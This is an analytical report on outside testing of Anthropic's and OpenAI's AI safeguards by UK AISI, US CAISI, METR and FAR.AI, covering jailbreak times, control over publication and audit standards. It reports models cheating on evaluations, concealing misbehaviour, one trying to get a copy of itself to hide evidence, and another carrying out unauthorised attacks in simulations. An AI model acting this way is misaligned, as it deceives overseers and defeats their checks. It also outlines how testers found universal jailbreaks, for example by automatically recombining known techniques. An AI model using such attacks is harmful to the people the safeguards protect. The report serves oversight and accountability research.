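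A good reply to this objection is that rising effort does measure the strength of the safeguards when testing goes in rounds. In the fourth round, the testers attack a system that already contains the repairs from the first three, so the time they need to find a flaw measures the strength of the repaired system. If that time rises from one round to the next, the next flaw will probably be hard to find too. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards in rounds, and its staff may well have the figures to support the view that OpenAI attributes to them.

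However, neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has published times for those rounds, so outsiders cannot use the reply to judge OpenAI's safeguards. The times would also need careful reading. Testers learn a system as they go, which makes later attacks quicker and hides some of the improvement. They may also run out of ideas, and a fresh team could then quickly find something they had missed. The last repair also remains untested until someone attacks the system again.

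A final round in which the testers found nothing would be some evidence that the safeguards are strong, but less than one might expect. Suppose a team finds flaws at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it finds none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. If the team finds none in 100 hours, one can therefore be 95% confident only that it would need more than about 33 hours on average to find a flaw. Neither company has reported a search by the institutes that found no flaws.

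### What the testers' access changes

The testers had inside access, which made flaws easier for them to find than for an ordinary attacker, so both companies can fairly ask readers to give the findings less weight.

The same access would make a failure to find flaws more reassuring. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw, which a team with inside access would find 90% of the time and a team without it 30% of the time. Finding nothing would lower the chance that the flaw exists to about 9% if the team had access, but only to about 41% if it didn't.

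The institutes have not reported this reassuring result for either company, so the testers' inside access helps the companies' case only by making the successful attacks seem less alarming. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the access helped the testers. A company could measure this by giving two similar teams the same task, one with inside access and one without, and comparing their times.

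Real attackers also outnumber a small government team and can keep trying for as long as they like. The four people who completed Anthropic's public challenge did so without seeing any classifier scores. Lacking the government testers' access makes it harder to find an attack, but not to copy one that someone has posted online.

Changes in access can also distort comparisons over time. OpenAI built new test configurations for UK AISI as results came in. If the testers could see more in August than in May, an attack that took them the same number of hours in both months would have become harder for an outsider.

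### UK AISI's own figures

The best public evidence from the AI Security Institute itself is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. The institute's staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

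The table gives the institute's four comparisons of how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak. The last comparison involves an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The time for the better-protected provider comes from Davies, who presented the same results.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
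| Recent systems from two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight and closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The main evidence that safeguards have improved comes from comparing two systems released six months apart. Testers broke the earlier system using a publicly known weakness, and it then complied with 98% of harmful requests. To break the later system, they needed a new and complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

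The institute describes the difference as about 40-fold, but this number is very uncertain if each time comes from a single search. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break and the testers had the same chance of success in every hour. The probability that the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first would then be 1/(1 + 40), or about 2.4%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the same model gives a 95% interval for the true ratio of about 1 to 1,600. The model is crude, and the institute may have chosen this pair because the contrast was large. The figures are much stronger evidence that one system was harder to break than they are for any particular multiple. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

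A jailbreak's success rate also doesn't directly measure danger. The AI Security Institute warns that a model may comply with a request but give information that is inaccurate or that a novice cannot use. For the other three comparisons in the table, the institute counted only jailbreaks that produced answers about as accurate as an unguarded model's, so those times come closer to measuring useful help for an attacker.

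Protection was much weaker outside biology. For the same model, the testers needed 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. One reason is that companies often build monitors for a single subject. Even within a subject, the institute found that a model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. The misuse safeguards in the September posts were similarly narrow, so the posts are not evidence of good protection against other misuse, such as fraud.

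The institute attributes the progress to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This makes it more plausible that the 2025 repairs helped.

None of these figures can be tied to Anthropic or OpenAI, because the AI Security Institute doesn't name the systems or their developers. The system that took over seven hours could be Claude, GPT-5 or another company's model, since the team had by then worked with most of the leading developers. A listener could easily connect the times to Anthropic and OpenAI because Davies mentions the work with both companies shortly before giving them in the talk. The institute also says it sometimes tested models with different safeguards from those on the public version,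 so even a correct guess might not reveal how well the public version was protected. Results for named systems probably exist in private. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes the comparison sound more general than it is. It describes a rise from minutes to several hours "between model generations" and calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The institute compared two systems and did not say that they came from the same developer or that one succeeded the other.

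The institute does not conclude that any system's safeguards are adequate. It expects strong safeguards to delay misuse rather than prevent all of it, because other developers will be able to build equally capable models more cheaply over time, and some of those models will be poorly protected. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare. By this standard, safeguards are strong enough if they delay misuse long enough for those preparations. Whether they do depends on much more than one company's classifiers.

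### Figures from 2026

The AI Security Institute planned to publish regular editions of its report, but its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes no second edition as of late October 2026. The newer figures come from separate tests. In April 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported that the institute's experts had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in GPT-5.5. That is longer than the ten minutes needed for non-biological requests in 2025, which suggests that protection outside biology has improved in at least some products, but the models and requests were probably different.

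OpenAI has also published its own measurements. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. The increase is large, but it covers only the model's refusals, on a test set that OpenAI chose.

Expert time may become a less useful measure as software takes over more of the search for jailbreaks. An alternative is to estimate what an attack costs, as FAR.AI did for four named models in July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks down into their basic techniques, recombined these automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

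The researchers broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. An attack that worked on Grok in every domain cost $58 to develop. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. Because all four models faced the same attacks, these results allow a comparison between companies, unlike the September posts and UK AISI's anonymous figures. The results also suggest that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards were among the strongest by mid-2026, but don't show how much the 2025 government testing contributed.

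FAR.AI warns that its results are "not a certificate of safety", and UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests when they tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards before FAR.AI attacked them, but the two teams also used different methods. FAR.AI used software to recombine known techniques and assumed a low-effort attacker. It found that for some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

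## Who controls publication, and how that changes the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI chose what the public would learn about the 2025 tests. Control over publication varies in outside testing. A company may summarise a test itself or publish an account that the testing institute then acknowledges. In other cases, the tester writes a report that the company must approve, or a public institute publishes its own report. A finding deserves different weight in each case because different people could have removed or softened it.

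### Accounts the company writes

Readers usually can't tell what a company's summary leaves out. One exception is OpenAI's summary of METR's evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, because both texts are public. METR, the nonprofit that had also tested GPT-5, published the evaluation in June 2026, and OpenAI summarised it in the GPT-5.6 system card in July.

METR had tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and noted that the model also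 concealed misbehaviour.

OpenAI's summary keeps the main points: an unusually high rate of cheating, an unreliable measurement, and METR's judgement that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It omits the three estimates and the concealment, and adds OpenAI's own explanation that the cheating may come from greater persistence and better instruction-following. It also omits some praise from METR, which found it reassuring that OpenAI detected such behaviour and shared the incidents. The omissions did not all favour OpenAI, but someone who read only the summary would think the problem milder than METR described. This does little harm because OpenAI links to the full report, but for UK AISI's 2025 tests of GPT-5, there is no fuller account to compare with OpenAI's.

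The September posts differ from such a summary because both institutes publicly acknowledged them. This makes it riskier for the companies to invent claims, but does much less to prevent them from omitting results. An institute may agree with every sentence in a post and still know of results the company left out, and the institutes' notes contain no findings that would reveal a gap.

### Reports that need the company's approval

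METR published its own report on GPT-5 in August 2025. In a note on independence, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in an online comment. METR had removed details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. According to Sato, the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

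The checklist is probably the most important of the three. In it, METR asked OpenAI about matters METR could not examine itself. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR's conclusions therefore relied partly on statements by OpenAI whose exact wording readers could not see, so readers of the published report might not be able to tell a carefully limited assurance from a broad one.

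METR gave more detail about the checklist in its November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A table lists five assumptions behind METR's risk assessment and summarises what OpenAI told METR about each. For example, OpenAI stated that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it was not relying on the model for critical safety work. For one assumption, the table records only that OpenAI shared confidential information. METR verified none of these statements and assumed they were true. OpenAI therefore supplied part of the evidence even where it changed nothing in the text.

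The November report includes a similar note on independence, which METR repeated in June 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential material, not approve conclusions about risk. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone, or any other changes it considered problematic. It could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

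The GPT-5.6 report is fairly good evidence that OpenAI used its power over publication with restraint. METR published its finding of record cheating and described incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A company determined to protect its reputation would have tried to remove these passages. OpenAI also reviewed the notes, which include the statement that it could have blocked some conclusions. Readers of METR's reports therefore know about this power, but the September posts contain no comparable statement about whether anyone at the institutes or the companies could veto a passage.

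### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with third parties that assess models before release on 19 November 2025, two months after the September posts (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). Testers may use the work for non-commercial research and publication if they reveal no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission and submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing anything.

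All three conditions apply together, so a tester needs approval even for a text that contains nothing confidential. The definition of confidential information is also broad, covering unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the contract. Under these terms, a tester who found something alarming before a model's release could not warn the public without OpenAI's consent. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and do not limit its reasons for refusing, though the full contracts may do so.

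Another excerpt, which seems to come from a different type of agreement, is more permissive. It lets researchers include results from the publicly released version of a model in noncommercial publications, and it ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. Testers' rights may therefore differ considerably between contracts, and readers cannot tell which rights applied just from knowing that a test was "external".

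OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR's informal understanding was narrower, covering confidentiality and intellectual property. The contract excerpts contain no limit on the review's scope. OpenAI may keep to the narrowest version in practice, but in a dispute the tester could rely only on the written terms.

OpenAI offers to pay all its private assessors and states that no payment depends on the result. Some decline the money, including METR, which states on its About page that it takes no funding from AI companies. METR does use free access and computing credits that the companies provide. The AI Security Institute is among METR's funders.

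These terms concern private assessors and might not apply to US CAISI or UK AISI. In the same post, OpenAI mentions its work with the two institutes separately, as one of several other kinds of collaboration. Its unpublished agreements with them could contain a similar clause, a weaker one or none.

### Reports the institutes publish themselves

In late 2024 the two institutes tested models from both companies and published the results under their own names. Their report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release, and included tests of its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the American team tried publicly known jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The British team used public and private jailbreaks and found that users could "routinely" circumvent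 the version of the safeguards it tested.

In 2024, two governments themselves stated that a named company's safeguards had failed. Neither government's institute published a comparable finding about Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems in September 2025. The comparison is not entirely fair to the later arrangement, because in 2024 the institutes were describing a weakness that researchers had already found in many other models, and the American team had used only publicly available jailbreaks. The 2025 attacks were new and worked against stronger defences, so even a short description carried more risk. But these differences do not explain why the institutes published no general result for either company's systems.

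The 2024 reports also show the value of publishing conflicting results. Each institute ran its own hacking challenges and compared the new model with the best of several older ones.

| Model | American tests: new model | American tests: best older model | British tests: new model | British tests: best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

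Each new model came out ahead in one institute's tests and behind in the other's. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the gap for Claude on the American set was one challenge out of 40. But a company writing its own summary could have quoted only the comparison that suited it, and readers would not have known about the other.

The report on o1 followed on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. It covers hacking, biology and software development, but not safeguards. NIST discloses that the tested version had trouble using tools, that the testers adapted their methods to compensate, and that a better-optimised version might score higher.

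A report published by an institute can still be incomplete. UK AISI withheld its biology results for both models, and the reports give no reason. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They shared the findings with each company before its model's release, and the reports do not state whether the companies could ask for changes. The companies might have had a right of approval in 2024 too, but if so, it evidently did not stop the institutes from publishing an unfavourable result about Claude.

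### UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In spring 2026, UK AISI again published its own account of a safeguard test, which covered GPT-5.5's defences against malicious hacking requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises the main findings. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards.

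A configuration problem prevented UK AISI from establishing whether the final repair worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) locates the problem in "the version provided" to the institute. OpenAI published the card on 23 April, and UK AISI's own account appears in its list of posts between entries dated 28 April and 5 May. OpenAI therefore disclosed both the jailbreak and the inconclusive check before UK AISI published its account.

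The two accounts agree on these points, so UK AISI's publication added few new facts about the safeguards. Its main value is that readers no longer have to rely on OpenAI's word alone. It also prevents a likely misreading of the system card. Directly after the passage on UK AISI, OpenAI writes that the launch version blocked all the verified, serious hacking jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. That statement concerns other testers, but a hurried reader could take it as confirmation that OpenAI had fixed UK AISI's jailbreak too.

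Only OpenAI has described UK AISI's safeguard findings for GPT-5.6, which was released to the public in July 2026. The institute's list of posts, which ran to late October, has no entry on them. OpenAI says the testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' decisions in real time. It says they found universal jailbreaks in every round, and that these worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks also did not appear to reduce the model's hacking performance on public benchmarks.

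| Point | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who described the safeguard test | OpenAI and UK AISI | OpenAI |
| Universal jailbreaks for hacking | One, after six hours | In every round, often within hours |
| Repairs reported by OpenAI | Several updates | Work to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks |
| UK AISI's check of the final repairs | Not possible | No result published |
| UK AISI's expectation | None reported | More jailbreaks of a similar kind |

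OpenAI deserves credit for reporting such an unfavourable result and the institute's pessimistic forecast, but it was less candid in where it put them. The GPT-5.6 card opens with the six most important things to know, including that OpenAI tested these safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. Readers learn there that external testers looked for gaps, but not that UK AISI broke the safeguards every time.

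OpenAI also describes its fixes differently for different testers. Four private organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI writes that it had mitigated all their findings before launch. It writes only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" UK AISI's jailbreaks. The difference may just be in the drafting, or some of that work may have been unfinished.

If OpenAI had left out the passage on UK AISI, the public would have seen only the company's own, more favourable test results. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark while the safeguards were running, and none after further repairs. Human experts at UK AISI, who had inside access, found attacks that apparently did not reduce the model's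 ability.

| Arrangement | Example | Who could remove a finding | What readers can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company summarises the test | OpenAI on UK AISI's tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 | OpenAI; the institute's rights are unknown | No detailed account by UK AISI |
| The company publishes and the institute acknowledges | The September posts | The companies; the institutes' rights are unknown | Two short notes without specific findings |
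| The tester writes and the company approves | METR on GPT-5 | METR, or OpenAI by refusing approval | OpenAI's summary and Sato's list of redactions |
| The institute publishes its own report | The joint reports of 2024; UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | The institutes; the companies' rights are unknown | The company's system card |

### The case for company review and the case against it

Companies have good reasons to read a report before it is published. A description of a jailbreak could help someone use it, especially if the company hasn't finished fixing it, and the company may recognise a dangerous detail that the tester thought harmless. Testers also see trade secrets. METR argues that developers should be able to share technical details without them spreading further, and considers it very reasonable for developers to check a report for accidental disclosures. Without such a check, a company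 might share less with testers, which would make the test worse.

Review can also prevent errors. While METR was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was using, and METR collected most of its published results after that warning. An outsider could hardly have discovered such a problem alone. Review can also be quick. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report on the model on 14 November and published five days later.

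These reasons justify less power than OpenAI's contract gives it. A company needs to be able to remove secrets and dangerous details, and it needs a chance to comment on mistakes. If the tester disagrees, the company can publish a reply. It doesn't need a right to reject the whole text. A conclusion can itself reveal a secret, such as how capable an unreleased model is. That is a fair objection before release, but a much weaker one once the public can use the model.

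The involvement of communications staff is harder to defend on these grounds. Lawyers can judge whether a passage breaches a contract, and security staff can judge whether it helps an attacker, but communications staff are mainly responsible for the company's public image. They may have only coordinated the timing of METR's reports, but their formal role gives readers a reason to wonder whether they did more.

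A veto can also change a report even if the company never uses it. Testers who know that a company must approve their text and want access to its next model may leave out a harsh sentence before they submit the draft, and no list of redactions would show the omission. A public institute that relies on voluntary access faces the same pressure, even if the company has no right to approve its publications.

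### How much a favourable report is worth

A simple calculation shows how control over publication changes the value of good news. The numbers are invented. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company's safeguards are strong or weak, and that strong safeguards would receive a favourable report 90% of the time. The reader then sees a favourable report. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the safeguards are strong:

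P(strong | favourable) = 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + q × 0.5) = 0.9 / (0.9 + q)

Suppose a reader is 50% confident that the safeguards are strong before seeing a favourable report. If the tester is strict and free to publish its findings, weak safeguards might have a 10% chance of receiving a favourable report too, and the reader's confidence rises to 90%. If that chance is 50%, the reader's confidence rises only to 64%.

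| Report the reader sees | Confidence in strong safeguards if q = 10% | Confidence in strong safeguards if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 90% | 64% |
| Unfavourable | 10% | 17% |

An unfavourable report remains informative in both columns. Readers can therefore give considerable weight to bad news that a company publishes about itself, such as UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6, and discount good news from the same company.

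Control over publication can raise q in more than one way. The company or a cautious tester may soften an unfavourable report until it reads as favourable. The company may also commission several tests and allow only the best result to be published. If weak safeguards have a 10% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that they pass at least one of seven is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The published report is then little better as evidence than in the second column, even though every tester is honest and no one has altered the text.

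Blocking a single report has a different effect. If a company allows one test and would suppress any bad result, q stays at 10%, and readers of a favourable report can still be 90% confident that the safeguards are strong. But a missing report also becomes evidence. A reader who knows that the test took place but sees no report should conclude that the result was probably bad, and confidence in strong safeguards falls to 10%. If the reader knows only that there was an even chance of a test, whatever the strength of the safeguards, the report may be missing because no test took place, and confidence falls only to about 37%.

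Readers therefore need to know which tests took place, even when they cannot see the results, but that information is often secret. METR (2026) restricts information about work on unreleased models, including the developer's identity, to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. The British government does not give ongoing updates on which models UK AISI is testing. Both have sound security reasons, but the secrecy makes it easier to withhold an unwelcome result without readers noticing.

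By this calculation, the universal jailbreaks admitted in the September posts deserve more weight than Anthropic's statement that the institutes' work had "materially improved" its security. A company could have made the same statement, perhaps sincerely, after fixing a few flaws, even if its safeguards were still weak.

### Publishing without a veto

Some later work gave testers more freedom. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. The companies gave it access to internal models and non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that none of the four had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

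The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR promised to note a redaction explicitly only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could have left the project before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed that it had taken part. Silence about other companies is therefore hard to interpret, because readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

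METR was unusually open about how its working relationships with the companies affected what it published. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Many careful authors would drop such a claim anyway, but METR acknowledges that its need for good relations influenced these decisions. It stands by its conclusions. Removing the veto eliminated one source of distortion, but the need for good relations remained as a weaker one.

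Testers have the most freedom with models they can obtain without the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, 12 of which involved a partnership with a developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Similarly, the two institutes published a joint assessment in July 2026 of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, though they had published nothing jointly on the safeguards described in the September 2025 posts. However, UK AISI does sometimes publish unfavourable findings about models that developers have given it access to. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

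A company can also withhold text from the public but let an outsider read the full version and report on what was left out. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) covered the redactions in its published review. Readers therefore did not have to rely on Anthropic alone to judge whether the hidden passages mattered. Anthropic also shared non-public material for METR's review of its February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim, and published its original review and an updated version, with an explanation of the differences.

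## Whether the accounts count as independent verification

The September posts are not independent verification. Government experts did the testing, but neither post describes a test of a claim the company had stated in advance, and neither institute published a conclusion about the companies' accounts. The testing was more independent than the reporting, but not fully independent.

Neither company claimed that its account was independent verification. Anthropic writes of working with "independent external experts", OpenAI calls its testers external, and neither post contains the word "verification". But readers can easily mistake government testing for government confirmation of the companies' claims. Established standards for checking claims help to distinguish the two.

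### What existing standards require

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that defines the vocabulary of testing and certification, sorts checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party check, the examiner has an interest as a user. The standard's examples include buyers, government purchasing bodies and regulators that protect the public. A third-party examiner is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first-party.

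The two institutes fall somewhere between second and third party. They are independent in the standard's sense because the companies do not control them. But the institutes test on behalf of governments, which protect the public and may also use the companies' products. This classification is a poor guide to the quality of their testing, since a buyer's inspection can be stricter than a neutral one.

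In the same standard, verification means confirming that a claim is true, with objective evidence that stated requirements have been met. It applies to things that have already happened, so a tester could verify Anthropic's statement "We have patched these vulnerabilities." OpenAI's prediction that monitoring would probably catch an attacker is about the future, so it would need what the standard calls validation, a check that a claim is plausible for an intended use.

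After the check, someone may issue a statement that the requirements have been met. SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the standard, calls this statement a declaration if it comes from the provider and usually a certification if it comes from a third party. The September posts are at most declarations, and even that term overstates what they are, because neither post specifies a level of protection that the safeguards had to reach.

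Accountants use a related procedure, the assurance engagement, which involves three parties: a responsible party who answers for the matter in question, a practitioner who examines it, and intended users who rely on the result. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for such work on matters other than past financial figures. The practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion, based on agreed criteria, that raises the users' confidence. According to ICAEW's *Three-party relationship*, guidance from an English accountancy body, the practitioner must have at least a typical user in mind, because otherwise it may be impossible to tell whether the criteria are suitable.

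By this standard, the companies' authorship does not disqualify the posts. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner does the measuring and often presents the results. The practitioner then reports whether the results contain material misstatements. Companies write their own annual accounts, for example, and auditors report on them. The September posts have no accompanying report from an institute on whether they are accurate.

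Assurance, which does not include consulting, has two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to give a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. Misstatements include omissions, whether intentional or not. If the practitioner can reach neither level and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

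### A proposal for auditing AI developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) adapt these ideas to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. They write that this kind of auditing does not yet exist, and they treat the institutes' work with developers as one of the pilots it could build on.

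They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice | About $1 million or more |
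| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the top two levels infeasible at the time. Some of them work for organisations that could sell audits or related services, such as the testing company UL Solutions, and so have an interest in creating demand for those services. But most of their criteria come from accounting, aviation and security testing, where those criteria have a long record.

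The access given to government testers in 2025 compares well with these levels. A level 1 auditor can use several versions of a model, switch its safety classifiers on and off, and see a limited amount of internal information. OpenAI gave UK AISI all of this for about three months. UK AISI also had some features of level 2, including time for extensive red-teaming. But even a level 1 audit ends with a conclusion and a statement of its limits. An auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber-attack. The institutes published no such conclusion about the safeguards they tested in 2025.

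An arrangement closer to an audit was possible by the end of that year. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits. The report set out Anthropic's own assessment of the risk, so METR had a claim to examine. METR lists such reviews separately from its evaluations of models.

### Six conditions

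Together, the standards and the proposal suggest six conditions for the independent verification of a safeguard:

1. The tester has no stake in the result. The ISO standard calls this impartiality, and defines it separately from independence.
2. The tester chooses the scope and the methods. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures of success instead of confirming an approach the company has picked.
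3. The tester has enough access to find out whether the claim is true.
4. Someone has stated a claim, and a standard for judging it, before the test begins.
5. The tester can report a conclusion without the claimant's consent.
6. After a fix, the tester attacks the repaired system again.

The conditions on consent and retesting are inferences from the definitions, and a critic might find them too strict. Auditors routinely accept duties of confidentiality, and Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and publish redacted summaries. These practices are compatible with the condition on consent as long as the company cannot suppress or rewrite the conclusion. Verifying a company's claim that its repaired system resists an attack requires retesting, because evidence from before the repair concerns a different system.

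The table applies the conditions to what the companies and institutes have published. "Not shown" means the condition may have been met in private.

| Condition | Anthropic with both institutes | OpenAI with UK AISI | OpenAI with US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the result | Partly met: no company control, but both institutes depend on voluntary access | Partly met: the same dependence on access | Partly met: the same dependence, and a task of supporting American developers |
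| Own scope and method | Partly met: own attacks, but Anthropic supplied prohibited requests and evaluation criteria | Partly met: own attacks, but OpenAI defined misuse and supplied the early queries | Largely met for methods; nobody has published who set the scope |
| Sufficient access | Met for finding weaknesses | Met for finding weaknesses | Probably met: early access, then the released product |
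| Stated claim | Not met | Not met: a policy to enforce, but no required level of protection | Not met |
| Conclusion without consent | Not shown: no conclusion published | Not shown: one sentence, reported by OpenAI | Not shown: only NIST's general statement about improvements |
| Retest after fixes | Not shown | Partly met: repeated rounds, but no result for the final system | Not shown |

The institutes have a stake in the result, though a different one from an auditor who depends on a client's fees. NIST says US CAISI's task is to work with American developers, so it gains little by announcing that an American product is still weak. Both institutes also benefit from a story in which they find serious flaws and the company fixes them, because it makes their teams look skilled and useful. The companies benefit from the same story, and neither they nor the institutes would gain from a report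 that the repairs were inadequate.

In May 2026 Chris Fall, then the new director of US CAISI, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The center's measurements can be independent in the ISO standard's sense because no company controls it, but that doesn't establish whether the center is impartial.

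A company can supply questions and criteria without interfering, since testers have to know a policy to check whether a classifier enforces it. It becomes a problem when the same company defines the harm, supplies the questions and then describes the results to the public. OpenAI did all three, at least in the early tests. Anthropic's case is less clear, because the company does not say in its post whether the testers had to use the prohibited requests it gave them.

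The most basic gap is probably that the accounts don't state a claim to test. To verify that safeguards are strong, testers would need a claim that testing could prove false, such as that a skilled team with a certain level of access would need more than 40 hours (an invented number) to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in November 2025, when it defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence for claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. It described red-teaming as something different, and listed its work with the two institutes among its other collaborations.

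Retesting an old attack may take only a few attempts. US CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. If OpenAI's repair had changed nothing and the attempts were independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five straight failures would therefore have been good evidence that the repair had some effect, though not that it would stop a modified attack. US CAISI may well have run such a test, but OpenAI's post doesn't include a result.

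### The case for calling it verification

The testers were public servants with expertise in AI and the relevant dangers, and there is no public sign that either company paid them. They also had far better access than usual. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, while a few collaborations with government institutes had involved deeper access.

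Both companies also disclosed embarrassing results, and readers can reasonably believe these admissions without a second source.

Close cooperation between testers and companies is not a serious objection either. In penetration testing, one of the best-established forms of security testing, companies invite specialists to break into their systems and then work with them on the repairs. Requiring testers to be hostile would rule out this practice, which Brundage and colleagues see as evidence that testers can think like attackers while cooperating with the company.

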